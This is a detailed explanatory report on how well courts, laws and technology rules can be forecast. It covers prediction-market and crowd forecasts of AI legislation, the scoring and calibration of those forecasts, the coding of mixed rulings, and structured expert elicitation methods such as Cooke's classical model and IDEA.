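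Until the end of October, Polymarket's price implied a 40% to 50% chance that the government would win, and Kalshi's was a little lower. The two sides' briefs, filed in September and October, hardly moved the prices. On the morning of the oral argument, 5 November, the government's implied chance was about 40%. It fell to 18% before the challengers' lawyer spoke, then settled at around 25%. It rose to the mid-30s early in 2026 and fell again. In February 2026, the Court ruled against the tariffs six to three (Bomboy 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*).

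Because the government lost, a 40% forecast of a win earned a Brier score of 0.32, and the later 25% forecast earned 0.13. The lower score is better, but it does not show that 25% was the right figure. Taken alone, the loss best fits a forecast of 0%, and a loss was also the more likely outcome if the real chance of a win was 5%, 10% or 45%. If the real chance was 10%, the government had a 90% chance of losing, and if it was 25%, a 75% chance. The loss is therefore only 1.2 times as likely under 10% as under 25%, which is almost no help in choosing between them.

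Testing whether a price of 25% is accurate requires many contracts at about that price. With 75 independent contracts, the share that pay out would typically differ from the true rate by about five percentage points, which is just precise enough to tell a true rate of 25% from one of 35%. The Supreme Court decides too few cases in a year to supply that many contracts, so tests of market calibration combine contracts from several years or subjects.

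Yes-or-no contracts also handle mixed rulings badly. A majority of justices can agree on a result but not on the reasons for it. The justices can dismiss a case without deciding it, or send it back to a lower court on a procedural point. The contract must still pay either "yes" or "no" under the platform's resolution criteria.

Suppose traders believe that a social media law has a 25% chance of being upheld, a 45% chance of being struck down and a 30% chance of a mixed result. A contract that pays $1 if the Court upholds the law, and nothing for a mixed result, should trade at 25 cents. One that pays $1 if the Court strikes the law down should trade at 45 cents. Someone who saw only the first price might conclude that the law had a 75% chance of being struck down. Readers can work out the 30% chance of a mixed result from the two prices together, but only if the platform offers both contracts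 and their criteria match.

The tariff ruling also left importers to plan for open questions, such as whether companies would get refunds and whether the president would impose new tariffs under other laws. Platforms have since opened more contracts on legal questions, including later tariffs. A company can combine several of these contracts, but their prices depend on one another.

### How researchers count mixed rulings

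The people who score court forecasts make choices like those that prediction markets have to make, and the accuracy figures depend on them.

| Study | A ruling that reverses only part of the lower court's decision | Cases or votes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues, 2002 term | Reversal | Dismissed, tied and unclassifiable cases |
| Katz and colleagues' algorithm | Reversal if the Court also sends the case back, otherwise affirmance | Votes that are neither to affirm nor to reverse |
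| Katz and colleagues' crowd study | Each vote scored as either affirm or reverse | Settled and dismissed cases |
| Stiglitz | Each vote simplified to affirm or reverse | Dismissed cases and emergency orders |

The line between reversals and other rulings can be arbitrary. In Katz and colleagues' published code, two rulings that each uphold half of a lower court's decision can be classified differently because one ends with an instruction to the lower court to reconsider. Martin and colleagues also count a ruling as a reversal if the Court cancels the lower court's decision and sends the case back. Under that rule, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on Florida's social media law would count as a reversal, although it did not settle whether the law was valid.

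In one term studied by Martin and colleagues, at least 8 of the Court's 76 cases (11%) had unclear results. The Court dismissed three without an opinion and split evenly in two, which left the lower courts' rulings in place. It decided another three in ways the researchers could not classify. The researchers excluded all eight. The true share of mixed outcomes was higher, because the remaining 68 cases include partial reversals and cases sent back, which the researchers counted as reversals. The published totals do not give a separate count of these.

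Over two centuries of the algorithm's records, about 15% of the justices' votes were neither to affirm nor to reverse. This figure is rougher and is not the share of mixed outcomes, because it includes justices who took no part in a case as well as unusual rulings.

Leaving out unclear cases makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because nobody knows beforehand which cases will be unclear. The 2002 model was right in 75% of the cases that were scored, but it named the right result in only 51 of the 76 cases the Court heard, or 67%. The experts could not predict a mixed ruling, because the form let them answer only "affirm" or "reverse". Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this excluded the partial holdings that matter to lawyers, but they needed answers they could compare with the model's.

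A company should adjust these forecasts for partial reversals before using them. Suppose a lower court has upheld a law and a reliable forecaster gives a 70% chance of reversal. If one in five reversals covers only part of a decision, the chance of a full reversal is 56%, and the chance of a partial reversal that leaves some of the law in place is 14%. The forecaster's record provides no evidence on how well anyone can predict partial reversals.

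The omission of emergency orders also matters because these rulings, which the Court makes quickly and usually without a hearing, can determine whether a law takes effect while a lawsuit continues. For a platform deciding when to build an age-check system, such an order may be more urgent than the final judgment.

### Forecasts that use text from after the decision

Researchers have reported high accuracy in predicting the judgments of many other courts, but much of this work does not involve forecasting. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7% involved forecasting. Most of the others used text written after the court had decided. Judges usually write up the facts of a case once they know the result, and they may emphasise the facts that support it. A program given this account can use clues to the outcome that were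 not available while the case was pending.

If researchers shuffle cases at random, train a program on some and test it on the rest, the program may predict a case using what it learned about the term's political mood from cases the Supreme Court decided later in that term. Stiglitz raises this concern about an earlier study that reported 74% accuracy on the Court's cases. Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by training their algorithm only on earlier terms.

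Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, applied strict rules of this kind to 102,721 ordinary civil lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 American states. They made a forecast at each filing in a case, using only the documents available at that point, and included settlement as a third outcome. They tested the method on the most recent fifth of the cases.

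The model's forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it gave probabilities that high at only about one filing in 20. When the probability of a win was in the middle of the range, the forecast was right about half the time.

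Disputes over business, intellectual property and property were the hardest to predict, and cases with companies on either side were harder than those between individuals. Technology companies are likely to face these kinds of lawsuits. After controlling for the length of the case, the researchers found that having more documents did not make the forecasts more certain. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful evidence.

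Settlement is the most common mixed outcome in civil litigation, and leaving it out distorts the other probabilities. In the full set of cases, plaintiffs lost 44%, won 22% and settled 34%. A forecaster who considers only wins and losses would put the plaintiff's chance of losing at 67%. The 34% is probably too low, because Lera and colleagues count a case as settled only if its record mentions a settlement, and treat other dismissals that end a case as losses. They cite an earlier study of two federal districts, which estimated that about two-thirds of cases settled.

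### Lawyers' probabilities and decision trees

Practising lawyers who forecast their own cases have more information than any outsider but also a reason to be optimistic. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial to name the minimum result they wanted and estimate their chance of achieving it. Compared with the actual results, the lawyers' estimates were overconfident overall, and experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than newer ones.

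The researchers also asked some of the lawyers to list reasons they might not reach their goal. This small version of a scenario exercise did not improve calibration. Thinking of reasons for failure may not be enough by itself, especially for someone paid to win. The lessons that helped tournament volunteers also covered base rates or warned against overrating change.

Lera and colleagues cite further evidence that lawyers' confidence is costly. Parties who turn down a settlement offer frequently do worse at trial.

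Many lawyers organise their forecasts in a decision tree, with branches for each stage of a lawsuit. In an invented example, a user sues a platform for $10 million under a new privacy law. The platform's lawyers think there is a 40% chance that the judge will dismiss the case. If the case goes ahead, there is a 50% chance that a jury will find the platform liable. If the jury does, there is a 30% chance that it will award the full $10 million and a 70% chance that it will award $3 million.

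| Result | Calculation | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Company wins at trial | 60% × 50% | 30% | 0 |
| Partial award | 60% × 50% × 70% | 21% | $3 million |
| Full award | 60% × 50% × 30% | 9% | $10 million |

The expected cost is 0.21 × $3 million + 0.09 × $10 million, or $1.53 million, before legal fees. Settling for less would save the company money on average. If the lawyers had considered only victory and the full award, with the same 30% chance of losing, the expected cost would have been $3 million, nearly double.

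A tree therefore corrects two of the errors that scenarios encourage. It makes people multiply the probabilities along a chain of events, and it includes the partial award as an outcome. It does not correct overconfidence, which compounds from one stage to the next. If the lawyers are slightly too hopeful and put the chance of dismissal at 60% and the chance of liability at 40%, the chance of paying anything falls from 30% to 16%, and the expected cost drops to about $820,000. The company would then reject a $1.2 million settlement that it should have accepted.

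The stages also make it easier to check the lawyers' judgment. A judge may rule on dismissal years before a jury decides on damages, and many cases that settle get a ruling on dismissal first. A legal department that records its lawyers' estimates of the probability of dismissal in every case can score those estimates long before the cases end.

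## Scored forecasts of technology laws and rules

The Supreme Court rules on nearly every case it agrees to hear, but a legislature can let a bill die and an agency can leave a rule unwritten. Forecasters of technology laws therefore have to estimate whether anything will happen. There is less evidence about their accuracy than about the accuracy of court forecasters. It comes from a few public platforms, and many of the published figures are final forecasts, made when the answer was nearly known.

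### A closed programme and its archive

In 2020, an American programme called Foretell began asking the public to forecast questions about technology policy. It was based at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and CSET's *Future Indices* explains how researchers there linked forecast questions to broader scenarios. The programme moved to a University of Maryland laboratory as INFER, and then to RAND as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It has now ended, leaving a read-only archive. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts. Staff published 409 questions and scored 298 of them.

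The 111 unscored questions may not be typical. In 2021 the programme asked how much money Congress would provide for chip manufacturing by the end of that year. Staff cancelled the question with the note "Mooted by current events" (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How much will Congress appropriate for the CHIPS for America Act*, 2021). Another question asked whether the United States or Britain would offer tax breaks before 2029 to companies whose AI models pass a security audit. Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave this a 21% chance, but the programme closed years before the deadline. Unscored questions probably involve slow or unexpected developments more often than scored ones do.

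The archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score, which compares each person with others who answered the same questions. The ranking can identify good forecasters, but judging whether the crowd predicted technology laws well requires looking at individual questions.

### Early and late forecasts

The table compares early and later forecasts of "yes" on four questions. The Brier scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so always answering 50% would score 0.5.

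| Question | Early forecast | Later forecast | Result | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts a law regulating AI before 2026 | 4% (May 2025) | 1% (final) | No | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| US brings in new or wider export controls on AI, May to December 2025 | 55% (May 2025) | 5% (final) | No | 0.61 | 0.005 |
| SB 1047, an AI safety bill, becomes law in California | 50% (late summer 2024) | 23% (September 2024) | No | 0.50 | 0.11 |
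| California enacts an AI safety law in 2025 | 51% (early 2025) | 47% (mid-2025) | Yes | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The first two questions come from the RAND programme. The final figures are in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* and *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*. The early figures are approximate and come from forecasters' personal pages, such as the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025), which listed how far the crowd's estimate had moved since each person's last forecast.

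Forecasters correctly thought from the start that a federal AI law was unlikely, but they were much less sure about export controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration withdrew its support for the rule in May, days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement "in the future", according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025). A replacement that applied to many countries would probably have counted as a yes to the forecasting question.

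No replacement came in time, but the crowd put the chance of "yes" at about 56% on 31 July, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. By 11 December it had lowered that to 10%. The passage of time alone could explain this drop, even if forecasters learned nothing else. If a new rule was equally likely to arrive on any remaining day, as long as none had arrived yet, a 56% chance over the last five months of the year implies about an 11% chance over the last three weeks.

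By the same arithmetic, the forecasters seem to have been slow to react earlier. A 55% chance on 9 May should have fallen to about 40% by the end of July if nothing else had changed. The promise of a replacement may have kept the forecast high, or many forecasters may not have updated, a failing Mellers and colleagues also saw in the IARPA tournament.

A fairer method is to average a question's score over the whole time it was open, as the forecasting website Metaculus does. A forecast that stands for twice as long then counts twice as much. If the export-control crowd had stayed at 55% until the end of July and then dropped straight to 10%, it would have scored 0.24 by this method, almost 50 times the score of its final forecast.

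Using this method, Metaculus staff reviewed 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, on subjects ranging from technical progress to new laws and export bans. The community's average score was 0.41 on the longer formula. A version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.36. Both are better than 0.5, but not by much, and the review did not report laws separately. In the review's simulation of how much luck matters with so few questions, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.41 nearly a quarter of the time.

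### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety rules on developers of the largest AI models. After the legislature passed it in August 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet mostly with play money, put the chance of a veto at about 50%.

In a forum discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, the questioner pointed out that the base rate for vetoes was only about 15%. Traders replied that this bill was different because Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House, had denounced it, which was very unusual for a state bill, and because Newsom was thinking about national politics. One trader put the chance of a veto at 80%. Another put it at 60% but admitted that their bet was largely an emotional hedge that would pay out if the bill they supported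 failed. Because traders sometimes hedge in this way, the size of a bet does not always reflect their confidence.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. A forecaster who had stuck to the 15% base rate would have scored 1.45, compared with 0.08 for the trader who said 80%. The base rate was sound. CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the 1,200 bills passed in 2024, and he signed 18 AI bills that year, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. But the base rate was a poor guide to this bill because its opponents were unusually powerful.

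Before the decision, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a veto 77%, a signature 17%, and the bill becoming law without a signature 6%. The last two add up to a 23% chance that the bill would become law. A separate Manifold market on whether the bill would become law was at 26%, and the Metaculus forecast was 23%.

Support theory predicts that listing a second route would raise the total, but here the total was slightly lower. Traders could profit from a price gap between the two markets, which may have kept the prices close. The markets covered a single, heavily discussed decision, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with an obscure bill.

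More money was at stake on Polymarket, where 519 traders bought and sold about $554,000 worth of contracts on the bill, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. In the last trades, a "yes" contract cost a tenth of a cent. A company could learn nothing useful from that price because the result was already clear.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that would require AI developers to disclose their safety protocols. The closest scored forecast is Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which covered any AI safety bill in the state and attracted only 17 traders. Its probability was 51% early in the year and 47% around the middle.

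The outcome was uncertain until late. On 27 August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that the bill faced a critical committee vote and that Wiener was still negotiating with industry opponents. Newsom signed it a month later. A planner with only two scenarios, a strict law and no law, would have covered the outcome in 2024 but not in 2025.

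### Laws that arrive late or in part

A yes-or-no question with a deadline resolves "no" whether a law passes late or never passes. In March 2022, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. Congress pass legislation authorizing at least $50 billion* (2022) asked whether Congress would approve this sum for the chip industry before 1 May. Forecasters gave this a 41% chance, and the answer was no. That August, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided the money.

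Forecasters can allow for delay by giving a distribution over dates. One Metaculus question, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021), asked for such a distribution. The final median was 30 May 2024, nine days after the EU adopted the Act on 21 May. But negotiators had reached a political agreement by December 2023, which made the date easier to predict because the main remaining uncertainty was how long the formal steps would take.

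Some people still misjudged those steps. In December 2023, Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) asked whether the Act would appear in the EU's official journal before 25 May 2024. The final crowd forecast was 16%, and the answer was no. The EU adopted the Act four days before the deadline but did not publish it until 12 July. Companies needed more than a forecast of the adoption date, because their legal deadlines run from publication and the EU has since postponed some of their duties.

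Metaculus users also forecast part of the EU AI Act's content. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covered rules for the large general-purpose models that underlie many AI products. The final forecast was 99% and the answer was yes, but the EU had already adopted the text by the time of that forecast. The question also did not distinguish between strict and light rules.

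The RAND programme handled a partial outcome better in 2022, when it asked whether Congress would pass a tax credit for making or designing semiconductors. *Will the U.S. Congress pass a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2022) gives the final forecasts.

| Outcome | Final forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for manufacturing and design | 24% | Did not happen |
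| Credit for manufacturing only | 56% | Happened |
| Credit for design only | 2% | Did not happen |
| No credit | 18% | Did not happen |

This forecast scored 0.28. If forecasters had considered only the full credit and no credit, in the same ratio, they would have given them 57% and 43% and scored 1.51. By the end, they gave one of the four categories only 2%, so they were not simply splitting probability equally. Partial outcomes are easier to predict when the competing versions are public, and all 75 forecasters could see that lobbyists wanted to add design to a bill that covered manufacturing.

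Similarly, when the programme asked how much Congress would provide for chip packaging, both chambers' bills already contained the same $2.5 billion, so the main uncertainty was whether any bill would pass. Forecasters ended with 84% on the correct range out of five, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. President sign legislation which appropriates funds* (2022).

### What counts as a yes

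The table shows how the resolution criteria of several yes-or-no questions treat partial results.

| Question | Partial result | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law before 2026 | An executive order, or a new agency rule under an existing law | No |
| New export controls in 2025 | Controls aimed at a single country | No |
| Export controls on frontier AI by July 2026 | A rule that has taken effect but is not yet enforced | Yes |
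| SB 1047 | A weakened but "substantively similar" bill | Yes |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | A shorter ban, or one tied to federal funding | Yes |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws by January 2027 | A law that overrides only some kinds of state rule | Yes |

Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* gives the criteria for SB 1047, and its *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gives those for the last row. The criteria are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the headline price will not know them. The 26% for SB 1047 included the chance of a softer bill, which might have cost a company much less.

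In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI regulations. On 6 June, Good Judgment Open asked forecasters whether the Senate would pass a budget bill with such a moratorium (*Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation*, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal, according to State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation*. The crowd forecast later stood at 3% and had not moved for a month, so it dates from after the vote and does not show what people expected in early June, when the outcome was still open.

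The annual State of AI report had predicted that the administration would use executive action to continue the campaign against state laws, and that the courts would ultimately decide the matter. An executive order followed within two months, while the prediction about the courts was still unresolved. The forecast covered events that the Senate question could not, but it gave no probability, so it cannot be given a Brier score.

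Similar questions can also get inconsistent answers. In October 2025, the page for PhilippSchoenegger's question listed related Metaculus forecasts. Forecasters gave a 2% chance that the United States would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026, but a 10% chance of a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models by then, although such a law would seem to be a kind of AI regulation.

This looks like the conjunction fallacy outside the laboratory, but there are more ordinary explanations. The two questions may have had different criteria, and people may have stopped updating the cybersecurity forecast. A company that used the 10% without checking the broader question would still have overestimated the risk, perhaps fivefold.

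### The base rate of inaction

Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce. State legislatures pass a larger share, but most of their AI bills still fail. In autumn 2024, the legislative tracker MultiState counted 694 AI bills in 45 states that year, of which 90, or 13%, had become law. A forecaster who gave every bill a 13% chance, without reading any of them, would have earned an average Brier score of 0.23.

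In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, one of the programme's forecasters, describes starting with the historical base rate on any topic and then adjusting for current conditions. For a bill, the right base rate depends on how far it has advanced. An AI bill introduced in a state in 2024 had roughly a 13% chance of becoming law that year, while a bill that reached Newsom's desk had about an 84% chance. Courts can also block a law after it is signed, as a federal judge did with a Californian law on political deepfakes weeks after Newsom signed it.

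Forecasters who expect inaction can score extremely well without showing much skill. Metaculus asked whether a Senate committee would agree in 2022 on how a federal privacy law should affect state laws (*Will the Senate Commerce committee reach an agreement on preemption*). The forecast was 1% and the answer was no, so the score was almost perfect. But if 13 such events each had a 5% chance and were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that none of them happened. A short run of 1% forecasts for events that didn't happen therefore cannot show that the chance was 1% rather than 5%.

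Predicting that nothing will happen also works less well for questions on forecasting platforms than for bills in general. Eleven of the questions discussed here have a settled yes-or-no answer, if any tax credit and any chip-packaging money count as a yes. Seven ended in no and four in yes. Giving "yes" a 10% chance every time would have scored 0.60, worse than giving it 50% every time. The eleven are not a random sample, but there is good reason to expect this pattern, because people tend to write questions about bills that are in the news and might pass, and ignore the hundreds that have no chance.

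Scenario planners make the opposite choice when they describe only futures in which the law changes. Suppose a team in May 2025 had written scenarios for three federal AI laws: one requiring licences, one requiring disclosure and one making developers liable for harm. The table compares three forecasts across four outcomes, which are the three laws and no law.

| Forecast | Chance of no law | Brier score |
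|---|---|---|
| Three laws, equally likely | 0% | 1.33 |
| Three laws and no law, all equally likely | 25% | 0.75 |
| RAND crowd's 4% for any law, split equally among the three | 96% | 0.002 |

Adding a "no law" scenario helps, but equal weights still leave the team far from the crowd's estimate.

A single "no law" scenario would also be too vague to plan with. Congress passed no law in 2025 that met the RAND question's definition of AI regulation, but it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images made with AI. California enacted SB 53, the administration stopped enforcing the export rule without replacing it, and the president issued an order against state AI laws. Planners who accept that a federal statute is unlikely could write several scenarios without one and estimate how likely each is.

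### How well market prices are calibrated

A large number of settled contracts should show whether forecasters lean towards inaction or excitement. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Among the political contracts, 40% on Kalshi and 31% on Polymarket ended in "yes".

Le measured calibration by comparing prices with results on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The equation is

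log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is close to zero, a slope b of 1 means prices match how often events happen. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table gives the slopes for some of Kalshi's categories at three times before the contracts close.

| Category | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | More than a month |
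|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every time horizon, and Polymarket showed the same pattern. If a slope of 1.83 is the only correction needed, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a real chance of about 83%, and a price of 20 cents to about 7%. Leaving out the middle scenarios causes the opposite error, probabilities that are too far from 50%.

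Le does not identify the cause. A pull towards equal shares, like the one Sonnemann and colleagues found, would move a yes-or-no price towards 50%, but traders' attitudes to risk and market rules could have a similar effect. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts were made at more distorted prices than single-contract trades. Evidence of the same pattern on Polymarket was weak.

Kalshi's political contracts had the best Brier score of any category despite their poor calibration, at 0.24 on the longer formula, compared with 0.37 for sports. Traders were good at telling likely political events from unlikely ones but understated the difference. A company that only needs to rank ten bills by their chance of passing could therefore use the prices as they are, but one that multiplies the prices by what each bill would cost it would need to correct them first.

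These corrections may not suit technology laws. Le's political category combines government policy with elections, and some of the largest distortions were in contracts on governors' races and the Electoral College. Contracts about the Trump administration, probably the group closest to agency action, had slopes from 0.54 to 1.64, so their prices were too extreme at some times before closing and too cautious at others. Le also excluded trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the results do not cover forecasts like the 1% for a federal AI law.

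Correcting with a slope above 1 also worsens a forecast on the wrong side of 50%. The RAND crowd was a poll, not a market, but applying the 1.83 slope to its 56% forecast for new export controls would have raised it to 61% and worsened the Brier score from 0.63 to 0.74.

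## Structured expert elicitation and its record on policy questions

Forecasting platforms work best with many forecasters and questions that settle fairly soon. Few people may understand a new technology rule, and questions about it may take years to settle. A company or agency can instead put its questions to a small panel of experts who follow a fixed procedure. The best-tested procedures have a good record, but nearly all of it comes from health, engineering and natural hazards.

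### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model with colleagues in the late 1980s. In this model, analysts test the experts before deciding how much to trust each one. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the method.

1. The analyst writes the questions that matter, plus about ten test questions from the same field. The experts do not know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them.
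2. Each expert answers every question with three numbers: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who gives 18 months as the 5th percentile sees a 5% chance that the true figure is lower.
3. The analyst scores each expert's test answers for calibration and for information, which rewards narrow ranges.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and averages the experts' probability distributions using those weights.

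The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that the N test questions actually produce s₁ to s₄. The mismatch is

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the answers fit the percentiles well, and a score near 0 is strong evidence that they don't.

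To score an expert's information, the analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. For each question, the analyst sums p ln(p/r) over the expert's four intervals, where p is the interval's probability and r is the share of the range it covers. The information score is the average of these sums over the questions.

Suppose two experts estimate how many months an agency will take to finalize a proposed AI rule, and the ten test questions ask how long earlier rules took. To simplify the arithmetic, assume each expert's information score is the same on every question.

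| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, in months | 18, 30, 48 | 6, 9, 12 |
| Test answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.27 | 1.66 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.186 | 0.023 |
| Weight | 89% | 11% |

Expert B gave much narrower ranges, but half of the true values fell outside them. Calibration scores usually vary far more between experts than information scores do, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

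Expert A puts the chance that the agency will finish within a year at about 3%, and Expert B puts it at 95%. With equal weights the combined chance is 49%, and with Cooke's weights it is 13%. Cooke's method also drops experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, which is chosen to give the combined forecast its best score on the test questions. If that removed Expert B, the combined chance would be about 3%.

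Many people use the shortcut of averaging the percentiles themselves. Here that gives 12, 19.5 and 30 months, which implies a 5% chance that the agency finishes within a year. This hides the disagreement by treating two experts with incompatible views as one expert with a moderate view. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging percentiles a common and "rather severe mistake".

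### IDEA and Delphi

The IDEA protocol puts more effort into improving experts' answers than into weighting them. It is named for its four steps, which Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* lists in order: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
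3. The organisers combine the estimates and show the experts how theirs compare.
4. The group discusses the question with a facilitator.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these into the final answer.

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, RAND's older questionnaire method. Classic Delphi keeps the experts apart, so a senior lawyer cannot talk a junior one into agreeing. But the experts may then never find out that they read a question differently, for example if one counts a temporary rule as "adopted" and another does not. IDEA lets them discuss the question, which can quickly reveal such differences, and then collects their final answers privately to limit social pressure.

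| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries | Summaries, then discussion | Individual interviews, or a meeting followed by private answers |
| Number of estimates | One in each of several rounds | Two | Usually one |
| Combination | Often the median | An average of the second estimates | An average weighted by test scores |
| Test questions | Not required | Optional | Required |

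Organisers can also combine the methods, for instance by applying Cooke's weights to the second round of an IDEA exercise. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five procedures for healthcare decisions, including these three.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends IDEA partly because experts can take part remotely, which makes it cheaper. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a trial of this approach in which 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Forecasters of regulation could likewise use events due within a few months, such as committee votes or filing dates, as test questions.

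### Evidence on performance weights

Experts need testing because most of them misjudge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used Cooke's model between 2006 and 2015. It is harder to determine whether weighting experts by their performance on ten or so test questions improves the answers to other questions.

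Researchers can rarely check this directly, because people use expert panels when nobody can observe the answer. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore used the test questions from the same 33 studies. They set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 splits.

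Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would happen about 0.1% of the time. Performance weights did better in 23 studies when the results were averaged over all sizes of split. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the 80% test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weights scored higher than equal weights because they produced narrower ranges, which the main measure rewards by multiplying calibration by information. On new questions, the average calibration score in the 49 studies was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so both scores are good. A company that cares most about avoiding surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights.

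Most of the gain in the accuracy of single best guesses came from asking experts for ranges, rather than from weighting experts by performance. The average of the experts' medians typically missed the true value by 1.46 times as much as the median of their equally weighted distributions, and by 1.65 times as much as the median of their performance-weighted distributions. These figures imply that equal weighting missed by only about 13% more than performance weighting. The comparison also favoured performance weighting, because it used the same questions that had set the weights.

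Robert Clemen raised the main objection to performance weights in 2008. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and scored the resulting forecast on that question. Performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same method to more studies and found a significant advantage for the weights across a set of 28, but no significant advantage in a later analysis of 40.

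Cooke replied that this test is biased against the weights, and gave a coin as an example. One expert says that the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%. The tester then scores this forecast on the removed tail, which it gave only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse when the tester removes a head.

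The bias in Cooke's example is real and also affects tests that hold back a fifth of the questions, but the weights still performed better in those tests. Colson and Cooke add that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those of the standard software. Cooke invented the model and so has an interest in the result, but has published the data for others to check.

Cooke and colleagues also tested the objection that differences between experts are mostly luck, since anyone can have a bad day or get unsuitable test questions. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences, the shuffled panels would vary as much as the real ones. The real panels varied far more, with p-values between about one in a million and one in a trillion. Luck may still explain the differences in some individual panels. In an earlier version, *Expert Judgment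 and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) estimated that anyone who claimed real differences in all 49 panels would be wrong in about ten of them.

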